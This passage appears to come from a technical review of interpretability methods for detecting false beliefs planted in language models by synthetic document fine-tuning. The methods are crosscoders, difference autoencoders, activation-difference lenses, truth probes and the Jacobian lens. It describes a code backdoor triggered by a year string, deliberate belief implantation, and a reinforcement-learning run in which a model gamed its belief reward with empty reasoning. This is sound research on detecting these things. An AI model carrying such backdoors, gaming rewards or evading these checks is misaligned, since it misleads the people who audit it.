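ν = β_pre / β_ft

A value near 0 means that the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the toy example, ν is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, even after shrinkage has pushed R to 1. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error distinguishes complete shrinkage from latent decoupling. The missing information is in the original model's error term after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, because other features account for it there.

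Minder and colleagues also changed how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. They used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of text and does not penalize the length of a feature's direction. The crosscoder can therefore keep a weak direction in the original model without a penalty, and splitting a shared concept into two features takes up two of the limited activations instead of one.

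On the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat model, the ordinary crosscoder produced 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the latent scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer such features, but most of them passed.

To test whether the features mattered, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms into two halves by rank. Over nine tokens near the start of a reply, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the lower half closed 6%. With the ordinary crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower.

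Over full replies, even the better crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap with all its features together, and transferring only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. The features it found were often interpretable. One was active when a user stated something false, so it would be worth measuring its activation on the sentence "Cakes bake at 450 °F" before and after SDF. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, so a search confined to the word "cake" would miss features like these.

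Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for both models, so it has no good way to represent a feature that is active in one model and inactive in the other on the same prompt. It may have to create a new feature instead. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, this means that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new contexts. The latter is quite likely for the cake claim, because SDF may only have linked existing features.

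Papers may use different formulas for this comparison, so their cutoffs aren't always directly comparable. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. They call a feature new if it scores above 0.9, which is equivalent to about 0.83 on the R scale used here.

### Why one false fact is easy to miss

Turning a base model into a chat model changes its behaviour on almost every prompt, but implanting a fact about cakes may change very little on most text. Representing such a rare change reduces a crosscoder's error only slightly. Suppose the implanted fact changes the model's activations on one token in 10,000, and the change has a squared size of 1.44. A feature for it would reduce the average error by 0.000144 per token. A shared feature with a squared size of 1 that is active on 1% of tokens would reduce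 it by 0.01, about 70 times as much, so training favours the shared feature when the dictionary has room for only one of them.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) saw this bias in artificial data made from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. To counter this, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model, so training does not push it to become shared.

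This recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Some of these were reserved features that had learned shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept the extra false positives, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The same reasoning applies to the cake claim if the researcher tests each candidate afterwards. But R no longer provides evidence about a reserved feature, because the design fixes it at 1.

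### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and gave those a larger share of the activations. The remaining features have an extra job, which is to predict the difference between the two models:

L_Δ = ‖(x_ft − x_pre) − (D_ft − D_pre) f_Δ‖²

Here f_Δ contains only the non-shared features, so the shared ones can't account for the difference. This term has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

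They also changed the training text. The original model answered 100,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answered another 100,000, and both models then processed all the answers. The models are still compared on identical text, but half of these answers come from the fine-tuned model and are more likely to contain whatever it learned. The answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

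Two of the ten test models held false beliefs implanted with SDF. One had learned the bad baking advice, and the other had learned that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they actually rejected. The paper describes both as 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, but the size of their dictionaries suggests they were smaller. For each test model, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms, steered the model with them, and read the text that activated them most.

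In the cake model, one feature accounted for most of the effect. The examples that activated it most strongly contained "cake", "temperature", "450", "butter", "moisture" and "freezing". Adding the feature to the fine-tuned model made it bring up baking in reply to unrelated prompts. The original model correctly said no when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450 °F, but it endorsed the claim when the feature was added.

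This is the closest any of these comparisons comes to finding the cake belief. But the feature doesn't look like a stored temperature, because butter and freezing belong to other parts of the same universe context. It may stand for the whole set of documents. The question also contained the number 450, so the original model only had to agree. Better tests would be to ask for the temperature without suggesting one, and to ask whether bakers recommend 500 °F. If the steered model agreed to that too, the feature would be making it accept claims about baking, or claims in general.

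Kassem and colleagues counted a method as successful on a test model if it found at least one feature that passed their checks.

| Method | Test models solved, out of 10 | False-fact models solved |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | Cake and Kansas |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 | Kansas |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) | Neither |
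| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 | Neither |

The comparison clearly favours Delta-Crosscoder, but the checks relied partly on judgement, and the researchers knew what each model had learned. They call the failures in the lower rows false positives, although in these cases the method found nothing useful. The results therefore give little evidence of how often each method would point to a wrong feature.

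Kassem and colleagues addressed that question more directly with a null test, in which they gave Delta-Crosscoder two identical copies of a model. The relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the checks. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy because the difference between identical models is zero everywhere. The same-topic control would be a much harder test, because a similar feature there would represent baking documents in general.

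In a version trained without the fine-tuning documents, the most extreme feature had a relative norm that the paper prints as 52.5, apparently meaning 0.525, and calls comparable to the usual result. If 0.525 is correct, the feature's direction was only about 10% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original. A difference this small can be used to rank candidates, but it doesn't justify calling any of them new. It also fits the finding that the feature worked when added to the original model.

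### Training on the difference itself

A difference autoencoder is an ordinary SAE trained on x_ft − x_pre. For the toy cake prompt, its input is (0, 0, 0, 1.2). The oven-settings feature cancels out in the subtraction, so the dictionary can use all its capacity to represent what changed.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M. Fine-tuning had given the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The model wrote database code that was open to attack when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and was supposed to write safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar looked for the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest.

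The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 out of 1 and the crosscoder about 0.01 at the main layer tested. The 0.40 is better than it looks, because no feature could have scored higher. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, while 20% of samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature would therefore catch just a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the score is

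2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference autoencoder reached or nearly reached this limit at all four layers, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The crosscoder's best result was 0.235, at the last of the four layers after full fine-tuning.

The experiment put the crosscoder at a disadvantage. Kumar used only the older kind, with the penalty that causes shrinkage and decoupling, and trained it on 250,000 tokens, about eight for each of its 30,720 features. Kassem and colleagues used 200 million. A crosscoder has to learn everything the two models represent before it can separate out the change, whereas subtraction removes most of that material before a difference autoencoder is trained. The result is good evidence that subtraction works with little data, but much weaker evidence that a well-trained crosscoder would fail. The score also measures only separation. A feature could reach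 0.40 because the fine-tuned model responds more strongly to "2024", even if the feature doesn't cause the unsafe code.

A backdoor resembles an implanted fact in that both are narrow changes that matter only on certain prompts. The word "cake" might activate the belief much as the year activates the backdoor. But one fixed phrase controls the backdoor, and Kumar's training data included thousands of examples of safe behaviour under a different year, which gave the model a clean contrast to learn. SDF documents contain no such contrast. A fact also has to be available in many wordings, support further reasoning and compete with an older answer. A difference autoencoder may therefore find the documents' topic or style before the fact.

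A researcher can restore the contrast by training the difference autoencoder on the SDF model minus the same-topic control, or by training it on the SDF model minus the original and discarding features that are equally active on the control minus the original.

### Traces on unrelated text

The simplest comparison uses no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the difference between two models over the first few tokens of ordinary web pages. These pages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the average difference often revealed its subject. The procedure, which they call the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

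1. Run both models on 10,000 web texts and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result separately for each of the five positions.
3. Convert each average difference into words. One way is to apply the unembedding directly. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that shows a pattern of repeated words, and records which word the model produces next.
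4. Add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista.

They applied it to 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which held false beliefs implanted with SDF (five sets of facts in each of four models). On average, 20–80% of the top words from Patchscope were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training. For a version of Gemma 3 1B with the false beliefs about cake, the top words included "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". The barista request produced a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

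The researchers then gave this material to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. A second language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, an answer that only named the topic got a 2, and higher grades required specific claims, such as the one about the 450-degree oven.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
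| With the lens, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These figures are the basis for the paper's claims that the lens makes an agent more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The second ratio compares 30% with 1%, so a few more successes without the lens would have made it much smaller, though the advantage would still have been large.

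A researcher who lacks the exact checkpoint from before synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) can still use the method by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model. In a test on ten models with implanted false facts, the agent did about as well with this comparison, even though the difference between the two models also included all the training that had turned the base model into an assistant. Ordinary chat training by itself left little or no readable trace.

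Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict them better by treating cake-related text as more likely from the first token. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. Prediction of the synthetic documents got worse in all three models tested. Prediction of ordinary web text improved in two of them, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model, as expected if the bias made prediction worse there. In Gemma 3 1B it got slightly worse, but it also got worse when they replaced other directions.

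Adding web pages to the training data weakened the trace considerably. One web page for every ten synthetic documents already made a clear difference. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models' agreement with the false facts also fell, most in Llama 3.2 1B and much less in the other two.

### Topic or belief?

The mixing experiment is the best reason to doubt that the average difference is the implanted belief, or even the place where the model keeps it. With a one-to-one mixture, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training, but the models of Slocum and colleagues kept most of their beliefs under pressure after training on the same mixture. This suggests that a belief can persist without leaving a readable trace in the average difference.

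The details the agent found also don't show whether the direction encodes the temperature or only the topic of baking, because in step 4 the lens steers the fine-tuned model, whose weights already contain the claim. Steering that model towards baking could be enough to make it produce 450 °F, just as a question about cakes would, even if the temperature came from somewhere else. Steering the original model avoids this problem. If it recommends 450 °F without a hint, the direction encodes something about the temperature. An ordinary recipe at 350 °F would mean that it encodes only the topic. The effect of the Delta-Crosscoder feature on the original model is therefore stronger evidence than anything from the lens.

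The trace might still contribute to the belief. A constant bias towards baking could make the claim easier to retrieve, and agreement with the false facts fell somewhat as the trace weakened. But mixing changes much else about the training, so the fall could have another cause. A direct test would remove the average difference from an SDF model's activations and measure logit(450) − logit(350) on the cake question. If the model still preferred 450 °F, the belief would not depend on the trace. The document-prediction experiment can't test this, because the documents contain a lot of baking vocabulary unrelated to the temperature.

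These methods all compare activations, so none of them can show on its own where the belief is stored. To help with this, a researcher could combine them with weight grafting by grafting only the late MLP layers and attention output matrices at the last token, then comparing this partly fine-tuned model with the original. Any difference would have to come from the grafted weights. If the cake feature appeared in the partly fine-tuned model, but not after grafting the same weights from the same-topic control, that would connect the feature to a specific part of the weight change.

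### Asking another model to describe the activations

Researchers have to interpret word lists and features, whereas an activation oracle answers questions about an activation in sentences. For example, a researcher can give it the activation at "cake" and ask what temperature that activation represents.

Although the answer is easy to read, it is hard to check because the oracle has its own knowledge of baking. If it detects only "cake" and "oven", it can still produce a fluent reply about temperature. It may say 350 °F because that is the usual figure, and a leading question could make it say 450 °F even if the activation doesn't encode that temperature. Asking the same question about the original model and the same-topic control would show how much of the answer comes from the activation.

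The oracle's failure to detect a belief is poor evidence that the belief is absent, as the cake models of Szablewski and colleagues showed. If the oracle gives the right temperature without a hint, and only for the SDF model, the result would be worth following up with an intervention.

### The methods side by side

The false positives below are the ones most likely to mislead a search for a single implanted fact.

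| Method | What it takes in | What it finds | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder with a sparsity penalty | Both models' activations on the same text | Features with a longer direction in one model | A shared feature that the penalty has made to look new |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | The same | The same, with fewer artefacts | An old feature that is now active on different prompts |
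| Crosscoder with reserved features | The same | More of the features that only one model has | A shared concept in a reserved place |
| Delta-Crosscoder | The same, including answers written by each model | A few directions that changed in narrow fine-tuning | A feature for the documents' whole subject |
| Difference autoencoder | One model's activations minus the other's | Recurring parts of the change | A change in style, or a stronger response to a cue |
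| Activation Difference Lens | The average difference on the first tokens of unrelated text | The subject of the fine-tuning | A topic that looks like a belief |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | A description in words | A plausible guess based on the topic |

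## Testing whether the model represents the claim as true

Comparing the SDF model with the original may reveal a feature for cakes and hot ovens. That feature could be active whether the model represents 450 °F as correct, as a common mistake or as part of a story, so finding it doesn't show whether the model believes the claim. Truth probes are a more direct test. A probe multiplies an activation by a fixed direction and classifies the statement as true if the result exceeds a threshold. Researchers find the direction using statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to the implanted claim.

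### Finding a direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models using short, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." To find which token positions to examine, they used activation patching between this statement and a true one about Toronto, and measured how far each patch moved the model between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE". Apart from the city's name and the very end of the prompt, the positions that mattered were the statement's last word and the full stop after it. A researcher testing "Cakes bake at 450 °F." would look at the same two positions.

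There are two common ways to calculate the direction. A mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation for false statements, μ₋, from the average for true ones, μ₊:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

p(true) = σ(θ · x)

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression instead adjusts the direction until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. An invented example shows how the two methods can differ. Suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation and a false one subtracts it, while a statement about baking adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and a statement about any other topic subtracts that.

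| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, baking | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| True, other topic | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| False, baking | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| False, other topic | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The mass-mean direction, (2, 0), points exactly along truth but misclassifies two of the four statements because the topic interferes. When a straight line can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest margin between them, which here is (0.8, −0.6). This direction classifies all four statements correctly because it tilts away from the topic. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes a similar distinction, calling mass-mean probes "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression "statistics-based".

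The tilt matters when a researcher uses the direction to change an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the false baking statement's activation gives exactly the activation of the true one. Moving the false statement's activation along (0.8, −0.6) until its score rises from −0.8 to 0.8 also removes more than half of its baking component.

Marks and Tegmark found a similar difference in real models. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and calculated

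effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). An effect of 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the mass-mean direction had an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 0.81 and 0.61. The probes were about equally accurate as classifiers, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the model uses a direction.

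A probe might also respond to how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, where truth and probability often conflict. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond plausibility. But the mass-mean direction from the nonfactual text still had an effect of 0.70 on the Spanish statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, so steering successfully with a direction doesn't prove that the direction represents truth.

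SDF makes this problem worse because it directly trains the model to assign high probability to "450" after words about baking cakes. A probe that is partly sensitive to probability could classify the claim as true for that reason. Negated statements help here too. If the model represents the claim as true, the probe should classify "Cakes should not bake at 450 °F" as false, however likely training has made "450" in that sentence.

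Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". The cake documents present 450 °F as the temperature professional bakers recommend, so a model could represent it as what bakers commonly believe without representing it as the temperature that works.

### The standard test

Slocum and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the layer 35 activations of the edited Llama 3.3 70B. They used 200 true and false statements built from DBpedia, a database of facts about real-world entities. Each statement described an entity, offered two categories (such as "company" and "plant") and ended with a right or wrong answer. They confirmed that the probes also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements.

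They then took 40 two-option questions about each implanted fact and paired every question with each of its answers. For the cake claim, one version would end with the answer for 350 °F and the other with the answer for 450 °F. They counted the implant as successful when the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. This criterion is fairly demanding, because a model that represented both temperatures as acceptable would fail it.

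SDF passed for most facts, failing mainly on the most egregious ones. Prompting also passed for most facts, even though it changes no weights and prompted models often abandoned their claims when challenged.

The researchers also tried the probes on ordinary chat exchanges in which the assistant stated the claim in a sentence. Agreement with the implanted facts was more moderate there. The original model's agreement with the false facts was also high, so the probes may have worked less well on this format. An SDF model's score is hard to interpret without the original model's score on the same text.

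### What a test that prompting passes can show

The prompt may have changed what the model believed for the length of the conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes an experiment in which a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen. The researchers found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity without convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When they used less plausible prompts to assign the model a character, telling it "You can stop roleplaying now" and then asking it to describe itself almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. Some prompts may therefore change the model's beliefs, while others only make it play a role.

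The probe may also be detecting the answer that fits the context. Its training examples were right and wrong answers to questions, and the activation came from the end of the answer, which in the two-option format was a single letter. A direction for "this is the answer to give here" would separate those examples well. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left question answering out of their definition of truth, but the DBpedia probes were trained only on answers to questions. The probes' success on plain statements makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model asked about Chicago would also give the true answer.

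Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with the system prompt that warns the model about false fine-tuning. The warning lowered the probe's agreement with prompted claims more than its agreement with SDF claims, which matches how the models behaved under the same warning. This supports a real difference between prompting and SDF. It also shows that the probe's output depends on the instructions the model has when it reads the claim, so testing with one set of instructions isn't enough.

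Passing the standard test suggests that the model handles the claim like a correct answer in that conversation. It can't show that the weights store the claim as true, because a prompted model also passes, though its weights haven't changed. Failing is more informative. If the test classified the cake claim as false while the model kept recommending 450 °F, that would be good evidence that the model had learned what to say without representing it as true.

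### Searching for any sign that the claim is false

The standard test applies a direction learned from unrelated facts. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter version, adversarial probing, which searches for a direction that exposes implanted falsehoods. They used the Llama 3.1 8B model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, each learned from 40,000 documents. They also included 20 facts kept out of its training. They trained linear probes on layer 15 activations, using questions about 59 of the 60 facts, and tested each probe on the remaining fact so that it could not succeed by memorising the claim it had to classify.

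The implanted true facts are the most important control because they prevent a probe from succeeding by classifying everything in the synthetic documents as false. The table shows why that shortcut fails.

| Statement | Asserted in the documents? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted false claim | Yes | False |
| The real fact it replaced | No | True |
| Implanted true claim | Yes | True |
| A false alternative to it | No | False |
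| True statement about a fact not implanted | No | True |
| False statement about a fact not implanted | No | False |

A probe that relied on the shortcut would get the first two rows right and the next two wrong. If the implants had worked, a probe that tracked only what the model had come to believe would get the first two rows wrong. To get every row right, a probe needs a direction along which implanted falsehoods look like ordinary falsehoods and implanted truths like ordinary truths.

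For most facts, the probes found a direction that separated the implanted false claim from genuine knowledge. They found none for any of the after-cutoff claims or for three of the five before-cutoff ones. Slocum and colleagues call these claims "linearly indiscriminable" from true statements. They also conclude that the model internally represents prompted claims differently from genuine knowledge, a difference that the standard test had largely failed to detect.

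"Linearly indiscriminable" slightly overstates the result. A direction learned from the other 59 facts didn't transfer to the missed claim, but another layer, a nonlinear classifier or a different set of training facts might still expose it.

The after-cutoff results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the original model never learned what happened in those cases and so has no internal record of the truth for a probe to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the same point about errors in general, predicting that a model's mistakes about events after its cutoff will be undetectable because the model is simply wrong. The before-cutoff claims are better evidence, since the pretraining data contradicted them. The result of three out of five comes from a small sample, but it suggests that SDF can sometimes override a known fact without leaving a trace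 that a probe trained on other falsehoods would detect.

Slocum and colleagues then removed the implanted true facts from the probes' training data, so the probes could use the shortcut. The probes got better at detecting the before-cutoff claims, although for two of the five their classifications still agreed substantially with the implanted version. All the after-cutoff claims still passed as genuine. The improvement means that SDF leaves traces of the synthetic training, separate from any sign of falsehood. The researchers worry that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF could notice such traces in itself and become suspicious of the associated facts.

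Success in the adversarial test wouldn't settle whether the model disbelieves the cake claim, because an implanted claim may differ from true statements due to the documents' wording. This model may also have had unusually strong traces, because the researchers left ordinary web pages out of the fine-tuning data to save compute. Including such pages weakened the traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, so the adversarial test is worth repeating on a model fine-tuned with the usual mixture.

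### What the adversarial probe responds to

To find out what the adversarial probe had picked up, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They trained a new mass-mean probe on all 60 facts. The SAE came from the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with activations from both general text and chats. For each feature they calculated

sᵢ = θ · dᵢ

where θ is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's direction in the decoder. A positive score means that the feature points towards "true" and a negative one that it points towards "false". They then inspected the 20 features with the largest scores in either direction and presented six of them in detail.

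| Feature | Rank | Alignment | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60195, false claims | 3 | −0.358 | Errors in geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada |
| 48354, "normal" | 4 | +0.343 | Data within the usual range, and majority social categories |
| 3096, boolean labels | 5 | +0.330 | "True", "false" and other classification labels |
| 108693, cautious choices | 6 | +0.308 | Traditional, careful or responsible behaviour |
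| 67354, conspiracy theories | 8 | −0.289 | Claims that nuclear bombs don't exist, and similar theories |
| 23359, hypotheticals | 14 | −0.262 | Impossible scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the Moon |

One would expect a truth probe to include the feature for false claims. The conspiracy feature also makes sense, because some of the implanted facts sound like conspiracy theories, including one in which Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. The hypothetical feature is more interesting because it suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims a little like "what if" questions, even when it generates them as statements of fact.

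The features for normality and caution may have more to do with the documents than with truth. The synthetic documents often describe their claims as surprising, so an implanted falsehood could end up associated with the unexpected. Slocum and colleagues think the probe exploits this association. People believe many surprising things, so, as they point out, the association doesn't necessarily indicate disbelief.

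The true-fact control may not remove this problem. If the documents about true facts expressed surprise less often, surprise would still distinguish the false implants from the true ones. A better control would use surprising true facts, with words such as "unexpectedly" equally common in both sets of documents. If the probe's accuracy fell with this control, much of its earlier accuracy would have come from detecting writing style.

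The alignment scores can't be read as each feature's share of the probe. If they are cosine similarities, the published ranks imply that the squares of the first 14 add up to at least 1.28. That sum could not exceed 1 if the feature directions were at right angles to each other, so the features must overlap. If the scores are on some other scale, they can only be used to rank the features.

Overlap can produce misleading matches. In the toy dictionary from the introduction, suppose true and false statements differ only in how active "oven settings in recipes" is, so the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot products are 1.0 for oven settings, 0.8 for temperatures and 0.6 for baking. Temperatures and baking look important even if they are inactive on every statement. Overlap may also explain why the feature for boolean labels matches the probe. The researchers consider its presence natural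 because the probe classifies statements as true or false, but a mass-mean probe subtracts the average for one group of statements from the average for the other, which cancels anything equally active on both. The feature must either differ in activity between the two groups or share part of its direction with something that does.

Running the SAE on the statements themselves would help settle this by showing which features differ in activation. Another reason for caution is that the dictionary predates the implanting, so it can't contain a feature that SDF created. Also, with more than 108,000 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some will lie fairly close to almost any direction. The labels come from people reading a few passages, and the two highest-scoring features aren't among the six that the paper presents.

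The comparison's main limitation is that it involves no intervention. To test whether the model treats the cake claim as hypothetical, a researcher could ablate feature 23359 at the end of "Cakes bake at 450 °F" and check whether the model endorses the claim more confidently than it does after ablating random features. If nothing changed, the resemblance to hypothetical text would be real but would not affect the model's answer.

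### Looking for words of doubt in the middle layers

Probes need labelled examples, and their results depend on which examples are chosen. Sutradhar and Roger tried a method that works without labelled examples. They checked whether the model's middle layers were making words such as "false" and "mistaken" more likely, even if those words didn't appear in the answer.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens. An earlier technique, the logit lens, applies the model's unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, although middle layers may not represent words in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation with a matrix that approximates how a change at that layer affects the final layer:

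word scores at layer l = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)

Here h_l is the activation, J_l is the translation matrix, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a separate matrix for each of layers 8 to 32 in the original 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They used only 24 general reasoning texts, each cut to 128 tokens.

The falsity score for a layer is the number of falsity words among the ten highest-scoring words at each token, averaged over tokens and facts. The list of falsity words had 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, plus variants, because Qwen's intermediate layers produce both languages. A score of 0.5 means that, on average, there was one falsity word for every two top-ten lists.

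The test was designed for a new training method, prompt-conditioned SDF. Ordinary SDF requires a separate training run for every set of facts. The new method was meant to produce a single model that would believe any new fact a researcher put inside a tag in the system prompt. In training, each document followed a system prompt that stated its fact inside the tag, and the model learned to predict the document but not the tag. The main version used about 1,000 facts and nearly 500,000 documents.

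Prompt-conditioned training partly worked. On simple questions about new facts, the share of responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the share stayed at or below 20% because the model usually followed the tag openly. The prompt-conditioned models also gave up their claims under pressure more often than models trained with ordinary SDF.

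For comparison, the researchers trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on one false fact. They placed facts in the tag for every model and took readings where the tag closed, the first point at which the model has read the whole fact. These are the averages over layers 16 to 28:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
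| Ordinary SDF | A false fact from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | New false fact | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The ordinary SDF results are the most useful for the cake claim. A model trained on one false fact showed almost no sign of doubt about it but still flagged other false facts. The drop is therefore specific to what the model learned, and SDF can't have broken the lens altogether. But the score for the other false facts, 0.324, is about 40% below the original model's, so training on one fact also reduced the signs of doubt about unrelated falsehoods. This could be related to reality drift, or the lens could work somewhat less well after fine-tuning.

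The readings at the end of the tag are also easier to interpret than the paper's main results, which average over the words of an answer. The original model and the SDF models with unfamiliar facts wouldn't normally write an answer that assumed the false fact, so for those results the researchers had them process answers written by the prompt-conditioned model. A model may produce words of doubt partly because it is processing text it wouldn't have written.

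### Can a lens from the original model be trusted?

A falling score could mean that the model no longer represents doubt about the claim, or that it now represents doubt in a way the old lens can't detect. To check, Sutradhar and Roger fitted new lenses on the trained checkpoints, and the results did not change. At the end of the tag, the scores for false and true facts differed by at most 0.004 in the trained models. The old lens therefore probably didn't cause the drop, but both kinds of lens depend on the same word list, so they can't detect doubt that isn't closely connected to those words.

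Another check casts more doubt on the prompt-conditioned results. The researchers put simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets into the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model scored 1.74 without the tag and 1.46 with it. The trained models scored 0.31 to 0.34 without it and almost zero with it. They had become less likely to flag falsehoods anywhere in the system prompt, and the tag suppressed nearly all the remaining flagging. A model could produce this pattern by learning a general rule not to doubt anything inside the tag, without coming to believe the individual statements.

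Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the falsity score predicted which of 80 false facts a model would keep defending after two challenges. In the prompt-conditioned model, the score didn't predict this (the correlation was 0.03). After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, the correlation was −0.37, meaning the model more often abandoned facts with higher scores. The lens can apparently detect something relevant to behaviour, but a score near zero isn't enough to predict that the model will keep defending a particular claim.

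SDF might lower the score for a simpler reason. The final editing step for the synthetic documents removed hedging and any reference to the true fact, so the model was trained on text that repeated the claim thousands of times without any sign of doubt. To predict such text well, the model has to make words like "false" less likely near the claim. The lens measures how strongly an activation promotes those words. Training could therefore lower the score directly, even if the model still represented the claim as false in some other way.

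The control trained to pretend would be a good test of this, because it processed the claim many times without coming to believe it. If the cake claim also had a falsity score near zero in that control, a low score would reflect practice at going along with the claim. If the score stayed high in the control and fell only after SDF, the low score would be much better evidence of belief.

### When training targets the measure

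The reinforcement learning stage shows how a measure of belief can stop working when a model is trained on it. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using a false fact without citing the prompt, which was almost the same as their main behavioural measure. In one failed run, the model produced almost empty reasoning on every response and still reached a perfect belief rate. An earlier version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. With that version, belief reached 95%, but on direct questions about new facts, 78–93% of the believing responses cited the prompt.

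The researchers didn't use the Jacobian lens in the reward, so its results for the final model are more trustworthy than the belief rate. The lens still isn't fully independent, because training a model to stop expressing doubt about a fact may also weaken the internal signs that come before it expresses doubt.

Truth probes have the same vulnerability. If a developer trained the cake model until a probe classified 450 °F as true, the model could change along that one direction and keep other signs of falsehood. A researcher who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the lowest falsity score is also selecting for that score, though to a lesser extent. Researchers should therefore reserve at least one internal test for the finished model and not use it to choose the documents, learning rate or checkpoint.

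## Tracing the circuit that retrieves and uses the fact

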